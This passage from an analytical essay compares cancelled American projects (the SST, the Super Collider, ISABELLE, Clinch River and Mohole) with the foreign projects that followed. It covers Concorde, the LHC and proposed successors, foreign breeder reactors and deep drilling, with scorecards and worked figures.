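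China has a design too. In 2025 engineers at COMAC, the state-owned airliner manufacturer, described a supersonic aircraft that would carry 28 to 48 passengers at Mach 1.6, with a range of about 11,000 kilometres, well beyond Concorde's, and a shape meant to soften the sonic boom. News reports gave a target date of 2049. COMAC is still trying to establish itself in the market for ordinary jets, and a date 24 years away is more an aspiration than a schedule. If the aircraft appeared on time, it would be smaller and slower than the one Congress cancelled 78 years earlier.

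### After the LHC

CERN shut down the LHC in mid-2026 for an upgrade that will take about four years. New focusing magnets will squeeze the beams more tightly where they cross, so more protons collide on each pass. CERN plans to start the upgraded machine, the High-Luminosity LHC, in 2030, and it should eventually collect about ten times as much data as the LHC was designed to. Its energy will be 14 TeV at most, 3 per cent above the present record. Extra data extends the search for heavy particles only a little, so the upgrade will not give access to the range that the Super Collider was designed to search.

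Physicists have wanted a larger ring for decades. In 2001 a group at Fermilab published a design for a ring 233 kilometres around. Its first stage would have reached 40 TeV, the same energy planned for the SSC, with magnets of only about 2 tesla. A second stage with much stronger magnets would have reached 175 TeV. The United States never funded it. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, remembers a "quiet sadness" among the physicists at Fermilab when she arrived a few years after the SSC's cancellation.

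The leading plan now is CERN's Future Circular Collider, for a tunnel about 91 kilometres around. It is really two machines, one after the other, and they do different jobs:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | electrons and positrons | protons |
| Highest energy | about 0.37 TeV | about 85 TeV |
| Planned start | late 2040s | early 2070s |
| Main job | measure the Higgs boson precisely | search for heavy new particles |

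As in LEP, the electron collider that preceded the LHC, radiation limits the energy of the first stage. The loss on each lap grows with the fourth power of the energy:

loss per lap (GeV) ≈ 0.0000885 × energy⁴ (GeV) ÷ bending radius (metres).

At 182.5 GeV per beam and a radius of 10,000 metres, an electron loses nearly 10 GeV, or more than 5 per cent of its energy, on each lap. Doubling the energy would multiply the loss by 16. The first stage therefore cannot reach the energies planned for the SSC. It would produce many Higgs bosons in much cleaner collisions than the LHC's, so physicists could look for small departures from theoretical predictions. Such departures could point to heavy particles that the machine cannot make.

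The second stage would pass the specification test with room to spare. The design uses magnets of about 14 tesla, and by the bending rule an energy of 42.5 TeV per beam then implies a bending radius of about 10.1 kilometres. That is the SSC's bending radius almost exactly. CERN is in effect proposing to dig the Texan tunnel again near Geneva. With magnets no stronger than the LHC's, the same ring would give

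2 × 0.3 × 8.33 × 10.1 ≈ 50 TeV,

so a machine of 40 TeV does not have to wait for stronger magnets. It has to wait for someone to pay for the tunnel, and for CERN to finish with the electrons.

WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost at around €16 billion, and Feresin's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) puts it at $19 billion. Both figures express the same estimate of about 15 billion Swiss francs, which covers only the tunnel and the electron machine. The proton machine would cost many billions more.

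In December 2025 the group that advises CERN's Council on European strategy recommended the electron stage as the laboratory's next large project. The recommendation does not commit anyone to pay for it, and the Council plans to decide on construction in about 2028. Private donors have pledged about €860 million, roughly a twentieth of the cost. Germany, the largest contributor to CERN's budget, objected to the cost in 2024. WinFuture expects the negotiations to be difficult, and Canelli thinks the scientific case is clear but says construction is far from guaranteed.

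If everything went to plan, a collider would reach 40 TeV in the early 2070s, about 80 years after the House voted to stop the SSC. A completed SSC would have begun colliding protons between 2003 and 2008, so the delay would be around 65 to 70 years.

China might have moved faster. Its Institute of High Energy Physics has designed a 100-kilometre ring with the same two stages, electrons first and protons later, and priced the electron machine at 36.4 billion yuan, or about $5 billion. The physicists hoped to start building in 2027, but they did not get the place they needed in the national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. Wang Yifang, who has led the proposal for years, said in late 2025 that they would apply again in 2030. But if CERN's machine has been approved by then, they will drop their own and ask to join it.

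The Chinese government chose to spend its money on other things, at least for these five years, even though China had the design, the engineers and a much lower price. Europe had not committed itself, and the United States was not competing for this kind of machine. This counts against the expectation that a rival will seize a lead as soon as it can.

In June 2025 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the country aim to host a different kind of collider, one for muons, which are particles like electrons but about 200 times heavier. Muons lose little energy when their paths are bent, and because they are not made of smaller parts, the whole energy of a collision is available to make new particles. A 10 TeV muon collider could look for particles about as heavy as those the SSC could have reached. It would fail the specification test but might pass the purpose test. However,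 muons at rest decay in about two millionths of a second, and nobody has yet built a collider that can gather and accelerate them in time.

### The scorecard

The lags below are counted from the Senate's vote in March 1971 or the House's vote in October 1993. Lags that have not ended are counted to December 2026.

| Test | Supersonic airliner | Proton collider |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Passed. Both foreign aircraft flew two years before the vote, and Concorde carried passengers after 4.8 years | Passed after 16.4 years, with the LHC's first collisions at 7 TeV |
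| Specification | Failed so far, 55.7 years | Failed so far, 33.1 years |
| Purpose | Partly passed. Fast travel on a few routes after 4.8 years, commercial success never | Partly passed. The Higgs boson after 18.7 years, the highest energies still unexplored |
| Continuation | Failed. Nothing in service since 2003 | Not passed yet. An upgrade due in 2030, no approved successor |

The two columns differ only in the last row. The airliner frontier went backwards, since passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. The collider frontier has stood still, and CERN has a site, a design and an organisation that member governments have funded for seventy years. A successor to the LHC seems more likely than an airliner as large and fast as the 2707, though neither is funded.

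Concorde produced 32 per cent of the seat-miles an hour planned for the 2707, and the LHC has reached 34 per cent of the SSC's planned energy. The similarity is a coincidence and does not show that a follower left alone gets about a third of the way, because the two projects had unrelated limits. Concorde's builders kept to a speed that aluminium could stand and an aircraft they could afford, while CERN was limited by a tunnel it had dug for another machine. The figures also depend on the assumptions and measures used. Concorde's share falls to a quarter if the 2707 is assumed to carry 298 passengers, and the LHC has reached twenty times the SSC's design luminosity.

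The shared failure on specification is better evidence, but two cases can't show much. If followers matched cancelled American designs half the time, two cases picked at random would both fail one time in four. If followers succeeded 70 per cent of the time, both would still fail about one time in eleven. The SST and the Super Collider were also not picked at random. People remember them partly because nothing replaced them, and would have much less reason to regret a cancelled project that foreigners quickly matched.

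## Did the American withdrawal speed up the foreign projects or slow them down?

The four tests show how far the foreign projects got, but not whether they would have got there sooner if the Americans had kept competing. The American withdrawals could have changed the pace of competition, customers' confidence, access to the American market, and the supply of money and specialists. They affected Concorde and the LHC very differently.

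### Concorde without a competitor

Until 1971 the European and American supersonic airliners each helped to justify the other. Owen (2002), in *Concorde*, a history drawn largely from British government files, calls the race between them "a pacing factor" on both sides of the Atlantic. In November 1962 R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, warned the Cabinet that American industry might later replace Concorde with something better, but also that staying out could mean giving up large airliners altogether. American officials felt the same pressure. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a memorandum of March 1964 in which a senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, told the Secretary of State that tying the American timetable to Concorde's was dangerous. He thought a better aircraft could arrive two or three years after Concorde and still take most of the market.

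Opponents of Concorde and of the American SST saw that each project was keeping the other alive. A British government paper of 1964, now in The National Archives, predicted that if Britain dropped Concorde, the Americans would continue with their own aircraft "in a more leisurely way". Senior Americans pressed British ministers to drop Concorde, and Owen suspects that some of them wanted to weaken the case for the American SST. The two projects could also have slowed down together. In 1965 there was talk of an agreement with Washington to co-ordinate their timetables, but no agreement was reached.

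Concorde's schedule slipped at about the same rate before and after March 1971, which suggests that competition had not been setting its pace. In 1962 the planners expected to carry passengers from mid-1971. Soon after the Senate's vote, Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* gave 1974 as the starting date, a slip of about three years in eight and a half, or roughly four months a year. Concorde entered service in January 1976, about a year and a half after the middle of 1974. That further slip occurred over nearly five years, so the rate was again roughly four months a year.

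Concorde's delays had causes independent of Boeing. The designers spent years on a medium-range version that they later dropped, and joint committees from two countries ran the work. The test programme took about 5,500 flying hours, compared with fewer than 1,500 for the 747, and more than 400 of those hours went to the controls for the engines' air intakes. Some participants told Owen that wanting to stay ahead of the Americans had led to hasty decisions, which may have offset some of the time the rivalry was supposed to save.

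The American withdrawal had a clearer effect on plans for a better Concorde. On 9 December 1970, six days after the Senate first voted against the SST, a member of parliament asked Frederick Corfield, the minister responsible, about a stretched version. According to Hansard (1970), the record of parliamentary debates, Corfield replied that if the American decision stood there might be "a much longer life for the standard version" and less need to stretch it. The British would not have to compete with a larger American aircraft. The reply shows how a minister was thinking, but it does not explain why the manufacturers never built the improved Concorde B, because by the time they might have done so, they could not sell the standard version.

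The cancellation may also have encouraged the two governments to pay for production, but this is only a guess. Shortly before the American vote, the newspaper report *Reservations on Concorde* said that the British Cabinet was refusing to authorise production without clear evidence that airlines would buy the aircraft. In April 1972, 13 months after the vote, the governments confirmed that they would build 16. The timing fits, but they had other reasons to go ahead, since Britain was still bound by its treaty with France and both countries had spent heavily. British cabinet papers were then closed for thirty years, so Owen's 1998 paper could use them for the decisions of the early 1960s but not for those of 1971 and 1972.

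### A clear field for CERN

CERN gained much more. Llewellyn Smith, who became its director-general in 1994, told Riordan that before the SSC ran into financial trouble in 1990, he had not believed the LHC could go ahead alongside it. In March 1992, when he was deciding whether to stand for the post, he expected the LHC proposal to fail if the SSC looked secure, and he doubted he could defend it while the Americans were building a far more powerful collider. Schopper, a former director-general, convinced him that the SSC would probably not survive, and Llewellyn Smith agreed to stand that June.

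This is a recollection from 18 years later, but Llewellyn Smith was close to the decision, and it is not the most flattering version for CERN. Some evidence points the other way, since CERN's Council endorsed the LHC in December 1991, when Congress still supported the SSC. But the Council had not yet had to find the money. With a 40 TeV collider being built in Texas, any finance ministry could have asked why Europe should pay for a 14 TeV one. The cancellation probably turned the LHC from a doubtful project into a likely one, in which case the world was never very likely to have both machines.

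It did not make CERN faster. The LHC's planned start slipped from 2002 to 2004 during 1994, the first full year without a rival. (Measured from 1990, when Rubbia, then director-general, was saying that the LHC could run in 1997, the slip looks much worse, but Llewellyn Smith never took that date seriously.)

Cost explains this delay better than the loss of the American competitor does. CERN's planners were already struggling with the budget in May 1993, five months before the House's final vote. Engineers then estimated that the machine and its experimental halls would cost about 2.8 billion Swiss francs. A year earlier, Rubbia had told the Council that 1.9 billion would be enough. Evans, the project's leader, redesigned parts of the machine to save a couple of hundred million, partly by using ordinary magnets instead of superconducting ones in the lines that carry protons to the main ring.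 The plan that Llewellyn Smith presented in December 1993 would cost about 2.4 billion.

The member states still hesitated. In June 1994 Germany and Britain withheld their approval, giving it in December only after France and Switzerland, which gain most from hosting the laboratory, had offered to pay extra. In 1996 Germany, which was paying for reunification, demanded a cut in its contribution. The Council lowered every member's payments at the meeting where it agreed to build the LHC in one stage.

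Riordan (2016) describes CERN's approach as "much more leisurely" than the American one, though he adds that serious design work increased after the SSC was cancelled. Llewellyn Smith's account suggests that if the SSC had survived, European governments would more probably have refused to pay at all than been shamed into paying faster.

### Why the airlines dropped Concorde

By 1967, 16 airlines had taken out 74 options on Concorde. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders" because they only reserved places in the production queue. Many airlines had also reserved American SSTs. The cancellation should have helped Concorde in one respect, because airlines no longer had a reason to wait for a larger, faster aircraft, and the danger Butler had described to the Cabinet was gone. Even so, no airline outside Britain and France bought Concorde.

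According to Owen, Concorde's prospects had always been dubious and became "even more problematic" when the Americans withdrew. The vote may have acted as a signal. *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial of March 1971, said the vote raised "fresh doubts about the future of supersonic flight". But airlines also had their own doubts, and Time reported after the vote that many airline executives, already short of money, would have liked every supersonic airliner to be abandoned or postponed.

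Airline demand for Concorde collapsed at the end of January 1973, 22 months after the Senate's vote. Pan American gave up its seven options. Minutes later Trans World announced that its managers would recommend dropping its six, and the next day Lufthansa said it would not take up its three unless the manufacturers drastically changed the aircraft. Time expected American Airlines to drop six and Continental three.

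Pan American's reasons were Concorde's high operating costs and its own weak finances. It had lost $150 million since 1968 and had just renegotiated $270 million of credit with nervous bankers. It calculated that Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. To cover its costs, the airline might have had to charge up to 20 per cent more than the $888 first-class return fare between New York and Paris, or about $1,070. The flight would have saved passengers three hours each way.

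The purchase price was worse. The manufacturers were asking $46 million for a Concorde with spares and between 108 and 128 seats, while a 747 with 375 seats cost $25 million:

Concorde: $46 million ÷ 128 ≈ $359,000 per seat

747: $25 million ÷ 375 ≈ $67,000 per seat

Even with the larger cabin, a seat on Concorde cost more than five times as much as one on a 747. Concorde would cross the Atlantic in four hours and the 747 in seven, so in principle each Concorde seat could carry as many passengers as 1.75 seats on a 747. Concorde would still be about three times as expensive for the same amount of travel, before fuel.

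Pan American pulled out almost nine months before the oil crisis, which began in October 1973 and is often blamed for these decisions. Pan American did expect fuel prices to soar as supplies dwindled, but the sudden rise itself can only have put off airlines that were still undecided. The 747, however, had been in service since January 1970, so airlines could compare the two aircraft directly.

The American cancellation probably weakened demand for Concorde indirectly. Airlines had taken out options mainly because they feared their competitors would fly supersonic without them, so each one that left gave the others less reason to stay. Time pointed out that Japan Air Lines, which had three options, no longer needed Concorde to compete with Pan American and Trans World across the Pacific. If Boeing had still been developing the 2707, Japan Air Lines would still have had to worry that its American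 rivals might fly that instead. The cancellation removed this threat two years before Pan American gave up its Concorde options. No airline is on record as giving the cancellation as a reason for dropping its options.

The withdrawals soon affected production. They left the manufacturers with options on 38 aircraft, when they needed at least 150 sales to break even. In 1962 the British Cabinet had heard that airlines might buy more than 400 supersonic airliners of all kinds by 1975, but by early 1974 a joint committee of British and French officials had concluded that the market had virtually disappeared. The manufacturers proposed building 60 Concordes by the end of 1981, but in July 1974 Harold Wilson and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to finish only the 16 already in hand.

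### The ban over land and the fight over New York

In the spring of 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. This ruled out supersonic service on routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which was well within Concorde's range. When Braniff, an airline based in Dallas, extended Concorde's Washington service to Dallas in January 1979, it had to fly the route below the speed of sound. It gave the route up as uneconomic in June 1980.

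The United States proposed the ban before it cancelled its own supersonic airliner, which suggests that the ban did not depend on the cancellation. President Nixon approved the American prototypes in September 1969. Two months later Hugh Jenkins, a British member of parliament, asked whether Britain would copy a total ban that, he said, the American government had announced (Hansard (1969)). The American government published its proposal in April 1970, while it was still asking Congress to pay for the SST. If the 2707 had survived, it would almost certainly have faced the same rule.

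The ban may help explain why some American airlines lost interest. American and Continental flew mainly over land, where Concorde would have been slow and burned a lot of fuel. The ban is a weaker explanation for Pan American and Trans World, which had the ocean routes that Concorde was built for.

British politicians had feared a worse outcome, a US law that kept Concorde out even at subsonic speeds. In the debate of December 1970, Tony Benn, a former minister responsible for Concorde, urged the government to warn Washington that such a law would cause a crisis of confidence. Another member pointed out that American airlines held more than half the options to buy the aircraft. Congress never enacted such a law, but New York nearly imposed the same result.

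In February 1976 William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, approved Concorde flights to Washington and New York for a trial of up to 16 months. The federal government owned Dulles Airport near Washington, and flights began there in May. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which ran Kennedy Airport, banned Concorde in March. It knew the aircraft could meet the airport's 112-decibel limit, but said it was worried about low-frequency noise and public reaction and needed to study both.

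The airlines sued, and Owen describes a contest in four rounds:

- In May 1977 Judge Milton Pollack ruled that Coleman's decision overrode the Port Authority's ban.
- An appeal court reversed him. It held that an airport could refuse an aircraft under a noise rule that was reasonable and did not discriminate.
- In a second case Pollack found that the Port Authority had delayed its decision unreasonably and treated Concorde unfairly.
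- The appeal court agreed with him in September, and in October the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

Concorde flights to New York began on 22 November 1977, 18 months after flights to Washington. For those 18 months, the dispute kept Concorde off what became its only profitable route. It cannot have caused the loss of orders in 1973 or the 1974 decision to stop at 16 aircraft, but it made a late revival of sales even less likely.

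Boeing's lack of an SST to sell may have helped Concorde's opponents in New York. With an American aircraft on the way, Boeing and the airlines that had reserved it would have wanted Kennedy open to supersonic flights. But the 2707 was expected to be very loud, and two noisy types might have united the opposition further. The federal government did not try to keep Concorde out as a foreign rival. Coleman approved the flights, and a brief filed for the government first raised the issue of unreasonable delay, on which the airlines flying Concorde eventually won. In 1978 his successor exempted Concorde from the noise rules for new subsonic jets, as earlier governments had exempted the first generation of jets.

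### American money and physicists at CERN

Within weeks of the House's final vote, American physicists saw CERN as the most likely place to continue their work (The Scientist's *Notebook*, 1993). The American Physical Society's *October 1993*, a short history of the cancellation, says that the LHC benefited most and that other fields of physics in the United States got no extra money as a result.

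CERN wanted payment from the newcomers. In 1994 a panel led by the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell recommended that the United States join the LHC and, by Llewellyn Smith's account, put the American share at about $400 million. Llewellyn Smith asked Washington for $1 billion. When officials objected, he reminded them that they had asked Japan for $2 billion towards the SSC when about a hundred Japanese physicists were involved, while more than 500 Americans had signed up for the LHC. In December 1997 the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation agreed with CERN to contribute $531 million, with $200 million for the accelerator and $331 million for the ATLAS and CMS detectors. The total was about a fifteenth of the $8 billion or more that the SSC had still needed.

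Other countries outside CERN also contributed, starting with Japan, which gave 5 billion yen (then about $60 million) in 1995. AIP lists contributions from Canada, China, India, Israel and Russia too. The SSC's cancellation did not free up all of this money. Llewellyn Smith believed that Japan had never meant to pay for the American machine, partly because the Americans had turned down Japanese offers of a joint project in 1984 and asked for money only after settling the design.

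The outside money did change the LHC, because it let CERN drop the two-stage plan, as Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb explain. This mattered more than anyone could have known in 1996. After the accident of 2008 the LHC could run at only 7 and then 8 TeV, the energies at which it found the Higgs boson. With a third of the bending magnets missing, as in the first stage of the old plan, the same current would have given only

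7 × ⅔ ≈ 4.7 TeV and 8 × ⅔ ≈ 5.3 TeV.

Collisions at those energies produce far fewer Higgs bosons, so the discovery would probably have come later. The United States provided only part of the outside money, but its share was the largest of any country's.

American help also caused problems. CERN had estimated the cost of the experimental halls before the Americans joined, and Llewellyn Smith says the estimate proved too low partly because of their more sophisticated detectors. Fermilab supplied some of the magnets that focus the beams at the crossing points. In 2007 the supports inside one of these magnets broke during a pressure test, which led to repairs in the tunnel while CERN was trying to finish the collider.

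The physicists moved to other projects more easily than the laboratory's own employees. Two large teams, SDC and GEM, had been designing detectors for the SSC, and many of their American groups joined ATLAS or CMS from 1994. Most of these people worked for universities and kept their jobs. At Harvard, for example, the SSC was one of four projects at the High Energy Physics Laboratory and occupied three physicists, four engineers and a large technical crew, according to The Harvard Crimson. A group like that could use its skills on another machine. The roughly 2,000 people employed by the laboratory in Texas had no university jobs to fall back on, and accounts of where they went are mostly anecdotal.

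### What became of the SST's technology

Nothing comparable passed from Boeing to Concorde. The day after the Senate's vote, NZPA-Reuter reported that Boeing might lay off up to 5,000 people and that General Electric expected to lose about 1,500 jobs. The Concorde programme already employed about 45,000 people and had a finished design in aluminium, so it had little use for specialists in titanium. The Americans had helped Concorde more while their own project was still running, when Concorde's engineers used an advanced flight simulator at a NASA centre in California under a joint airworthiness programme.

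Most of what the Americans had learned stayed in the United States. McLean writes that during NASA's supersonic research of the 1970s, the agency and the manufacturers shared results almost immediately. Some ideas reached ordinary aircraft. Boeing had planned to show the 2707's main flight instruments on electronic screens. NASA tested such screens in a converted 737 during the 1970s, and Boeing then used them in the 767. The 767's screens could plausibly be traced to the 2707, but others were also working on cockpit screens.

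For a few days in March 1971, it seemed that Japan might take over the whole SST project. The American Broadcasting Company reported that Japanese industry had offered $1 billion for it and that American firms were forming a consortium to stop the sale. Officials in Tokyo denied the report, and nobody in Washington confirmed it. Two days later, The Press' *Bid to save aviation jobs* (1971) described a rumour of a much smaller offer, in which Japanese companies would buy the blueprints, tools and unfinished prototypes for ten cents on the dollar. That would have been about $86 million, based on the $864 million the government had spent.

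Three Japanese aircraft manufacturers, including Mitsubishi and Kawasaki, said they had no such plans, and Boeing said none of them had been in touch. The State Department confirmed one inquiry, from the Ataka Trading Company, but no sale followed. The episode is thin evidence of foreign demand. At most it suggests that no foreign manufacturer wanted the world's most advanced airliner design enough to make a public offer, even at a tenth of what it had cost. A buyer would also have needed billions for production.

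### Which effects are documented

| Channel | Effect on the follower | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concorde loses its rival | Little change of pace, less pressure to improve | Schedules and a minister's reply. The link to Concorde B is inferred |
| CERN loses its rival | Made approval of the LHC much more likely | Recollections of CERN's next director-general |
| Airlines read the vote as a signal | Against Concorde, probably weakly | Inferred. Pan American's recorded reasons were cost, fuel and debt |
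| Access to the American market | Against Concorde | The ban and the New York case are documented. A link to the cancellation is not |
| Money and physicists | In favour of the LHC | Documented in an agreement worth $531 million |
| Staff and technology from the SST | None found on Concorde | Layoffs documented, no transfer abroad |

On balance, the American withdrawal helped the LHC and slightly harmed Concorde, probably mainly because of timing. By 1971 Concorde had its design, government money and prototypes, and lacked only customers, which an American cancellation could not provide. In 1993 CERN still needed approval, partners and physicists, and the end of the SSC made all three easier to get.

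## Did other cancelled American projects go the same way?

Two of four other cancelled American projects resemble the SST and the Super Collider, because no other country has yet matched what the Americans gave up. They are Project Mohole, an attempt to drill through the Earth's crust, and the last Apollo landings. By the time the US government stopped the other two, the ISABELLE collider and the Clinch River breeder reactor, in October 1983, foreign machines had already overtaken them in important ways.

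### ISABELLE

Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, broke ground for a proton collider called ISABELLE in October 1978. It was to reach 0.8 TeV, and physicists hoped to use it to find the W and Z bosons. The design depended on superconducting magnets, which proved hard to manufacture. According to Brookhaven's *RHIC history*, problems with the magnets in 1981 led the laboratory to switch to a different design, the Colliding Beam Accelerator.

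CERN looked for the same particles with a machine it already had. Its Super Proton Synchrotron normally fired protons at fixed targets, and Carlo Rubbia proposed sending antiprotons round the same ring in the opposite direction. An antiproton has the opposite charge to a proton, so the same magnets can steer both beams and no second ring is needed. Because antiprotons are hard to make, the converted machine's luminosity was several thousand times lower than the 10³³ or so planned for ISABELLE, but it was enough to find both particles. The first collisions came in July 1981, at 0.54 TeV. CERN announced the W in January 1983 and the Z that June.

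In July 1983, a panel unanimously recommended the Super Collider but split over giving up Brookhaven's collider, the CBA, according to Physics Today's *Panel says* (1983). Physics Today's *DOE answers to Congress as it officially kills Brookhaven CBA* reports that the panel first voted 9 to 8 against continuing the CBA, and that the final vote was 10 to 7 against. The panel could only advise, and Energy Secretary Donald Hodel announced the cancellation on 18 October, although many accounts date it to July.

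By then the government had spent $200 million. Brookhaven had finished the tunnel, and eight production magnets had met every requirement. William Carney, the local congressman, asked how he could defend leaving a "concrete doughnut" in his district for a machine that might cost $2 billion or $8 billion. Stanley Wojcicki, who had led the panel, replied that Brookhaven's collider was not essential and might hinder the larger one. He also admitted that the larger one might not keep its federal funding for a decade or more. Congress cancelled the larger collider ten years later, so neither was completed.

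Physics Today called the Brookhaven machine a victim of CERN's success as well as of its own delays. CERN's success was therefore part of the reason the US cancelled the project. CERN discovered the W about nine months before the cancellation, which delayed neither that discovery nor the discovery of the Z.

But CERN had not matched ISABELLE's design. Fermilab's Tevatron soon passed the planned energy, but no foreign collider combined that energy with a luminosity of 10³³ until the LHC did in 2011, some 28 years after the cancellation. This delay did little obvious harm, because physicists had found the particles they most wanted with a weaker machine. Brookhaven later reused ISABELLE's tunnel for a collider of heavy atomic nuclei, which opened in 2000.

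### The Clinch River breeder reactor

Ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. A breeder reactor turns uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest, into plutonium, making more plutonium than it uses. This works best with fast neutrons. Water would slow them down, so engineers usually cool the core with liquid sodium, which burns in air and reacts violently with water.

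The government planned a 350-megawatt demonstration breeder reactor on the Clinch River in Tennessee. Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, report that its estimated cost rose from $699 million in 1972 to $1.7 billion in 1974 and over $4 billion in 1983. The electricity companies had promised $257 million plus interest, more than a third of the first estimate. By 1983 interest had raised their commitment to $340 million, but this was about 8 per cent of the latest estimate, and the government would have had to pay nearly all the rest. As with the SST, the companies meant to use the technology did not want to pay for it.

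Breeders were also becoming less necessary. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that American nuclear plants would have a capacity of about 2,000 gigawatts by 2008, enough to use up the country's cheap uranium. Actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. Also in 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium it had separated with American help, and President Carter later tried to stop the project because he feared that other countries would do the same. President Reagan revived it. But according to a 1982 study for the conservative Heritage Foundation, uranium would have to cost nearly 18 times as much before a breeder paid for itself. It is useful that a conservative study agreed with Cochran on this point, because he worked for an environmental group that opposed breeders.

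The Senate ended the project by 56 votes to 40 on 26 October 1983, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*. (Cochran and colleagues give 23 October, but that was a Sunday.) By then the project had cost about $1.7 billion, and most of its components were ready or on order.

Several countries already had breeders or were building them:

| Reactor | Electrical output | First electricity | Position in 2026 |
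|---|---|---|---|
| Phénix, France | 250 MW | December 1973 | Closed |
| BN-600, Russia | 600 MW | April 1980 | Running, licensed to 2040 |
| Superphénix, France | 1,200 MW | January 1986 | Closed, last ran in 1996 |
| Monju, Japan | 280 MW | August 1995 | Closed |
| BN-800, Russia | 789 MW | December 2015 | Running |
| CFR-600, China | 600 MW | No confirmed date | First unit began low-power running in 2023 |
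| PFBR, India | 500 MW | None by April 2026 | First chain reaction in April 2026 |

Superphénix was more than three times as powerful as the American design, but it seldom worked. Schneider (2009), in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*, describes a sodium leak, a turbine hall whose roof collapsed under snow, and years of legal disputes. The reactor generated 8.2 terawatt-hours in just under 11 years. At its full output of 1.24 gigawatts it would have generated about 119, so it produced only

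8.2 ÷ 119 ≈ 7 per cent

of what it could have. Uranium had fallen from $40 a pound to $15 by the time it started, which removed the main reason for building it. In 1976 André Giraud, the head of France's atomic energy commission, had forecast 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000. That year not one reactor of Superphénix's size was running.

Japan did worse with its Monju reactor, which had a sodium leak and fire less than four months after it first supplied electricity. It restarted briefly in 2010, and the government decided to close it in 2016.

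Russia has done best. The BN-600 was larger than the Clinch River reactor and had been supplying electricity for three and a half years when the Senate voted. World Nuclear News' *Beloyarsk BN-600 fast neutron reactor gets 15-year extension* reports that its licence now runs to 2040, which would give it 60 years of operation. Although the reactor has been reliable, it isn't really a breeder, because it has run mainly on enriched uranium and has consumed more fissile material than it produced. The larger BN-800 has run on a full load of plutonium-based fuel since 2022. Russia wants to pour the first concrete for the still larger BN-1200 by the end of 2027 and finish it in 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *BN-1200 targeted for construction start in 2027*.

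India began building its reactor in 2004 and planned to run it from 2010. The reactor achieved a sustained chain reaction on 6 April 2026, by which time its estimated cost had risen from 34.9 billion rupees to 81.8 billion (IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026)). India kept going partly because it has little uranium of its own and, for decades, could buy hardly any abroad.

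China's first CFR-600 kept to its construction schedule. *China started operation of its first CFR-600 breeder reactor* (Zhang, 2023) reports that it was running at low power by mid-2023, on enriched uranium from Russia, but was not yet connected to the grid that October. Construction of a second unit began in December 2020, and the World Nuclear Association's *Xiapu 2* lists no electricity from that unit. In April 2026 the Indian government said that India would be only the second country, after Russia, to operate a reactor of this kind, which suggests that it did not count China's reactor as fully operational (Press Information Bureau, *Indigenously built 500 MWe fast breeder reactor attains first criticality*, 2026). China has nevertheless designed a larger commercial model, the CFR1000, according to CGTN (2025).

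Foreign reactors therefore passed the existence test ten years before the American cancellation and matched the planned size three and a half years before it. If the test also requires plutonium fuel, Superphénix matched the design in January 1986, a little over two years after the vote. Nobody has built breeders that can compete with ordinary reactors, which was the project's purpose. The experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials doubt that anyone will soon, although the panel's *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* notes that contributor Gennadi Pshakin does not share that pessimism.

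### Project Mohole

In the late 1950s, American scientists proposed drilling through the Earth's crust to the mantle, which makes up most of the planet's volume. The boundary between the two, where seismic waves speed up, is called the Moho after the geophysicist Andrija Mohorovičić. The crust is only about six kilometres thick under much of the ocean, compared with 30 to 50 under the continents, so they would have to drill at sea, from a ship that stayed in place without anchors above several kilometres of water.

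The first trial, in 1961, went well. A drilling barge off the Mexican coast used propellers to hold its position in 11,700 feet of water. The deepest of its five holes went 601 feet (183 metres) below the seafloor, through 557 feet of sediment and into the basalt beneath, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Project Mohole*. Nobody had sampled that basalt layer before. The mantle was about five kilometres further down.

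Congress approved more than $40 million in 1962, but the project ran into delays, rising costs and disputes over who was in charge. It also lost its chief protector in the House when Albert Thomas, a Texan who chaired the subcommittee handling its budget, died in early 1966. Congress stopped it later that year, before the main drilling began.

The Soviet Union started a deep hole in 1970, on the Kola Peninsula near Norway, and reached 12,262 metres in 1989. The hole holds the record for depth and is nearly 70 times as deep as the American trial hole. But the crust at Kola is about 35 kilometres thick, so the drillers were still some 23 kilometres from the mantle when they stopped. The rock at the bottom was at about 180 °C, much hotter than they had expected, and tended to close up around the drill. Soviet scientists used the hole to answer different questions from the American project's,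 about the continental crust.

The Americans themselves returned to ocean drilling within two years of cancelling Mohole. From 1968 the *Glomar Challenger* drilled many shallow holes across the world's oceans, which helped to confirm that the seafloor spreads outwards from mid-ocean ridges. In *Scientific Ocean Drilling, from AMSOC to COMPOST*, Winterer (2000) calls Mohole "bungled" but describes more than thirty years of energetic support for ocean drilling afterwards. Cancelling Mohole, the most ambitious project, left room for a cheaper one that probably produced more science.

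Japan built the first foreign ship that had reaching the mantle among its goals. The *Chikyu* entered service in 2005 and could in principle drill seven kilometres below the seafloor. Drilling that deep requires a riser, a wide pipe around the drill through which mud carries broken rock back to the ship. The riser could reach through only about 2,500 metres of water, and the seafloor above thin ocean crust is usually deeper than that. The ship's deepest scientific hole, finished in 2019, went down about 3,260 metres near the Japanese coast, where the crust is much thicker. China's *Meng Xiang*, which entered service in late 2024, can drill to 11 kilometres below the sea surface, and reaching the mantle is one of its stated aims.

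Invention & Technology's *Why Mohole Was No Hole* says that nobody has reached the mantle, and no team is known to have drilled through intact ocean crust since. But in 2023 an American ship recovered more than a kilometre of mantle rock from a place in the Atlantic where movements of the crust had brought it close to the seafloor. Seawater had altered the rock, but geologists learned much of what they had hoped to from Mohole without crossing the boundary between crust and mantle.

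### The last Apollo landings

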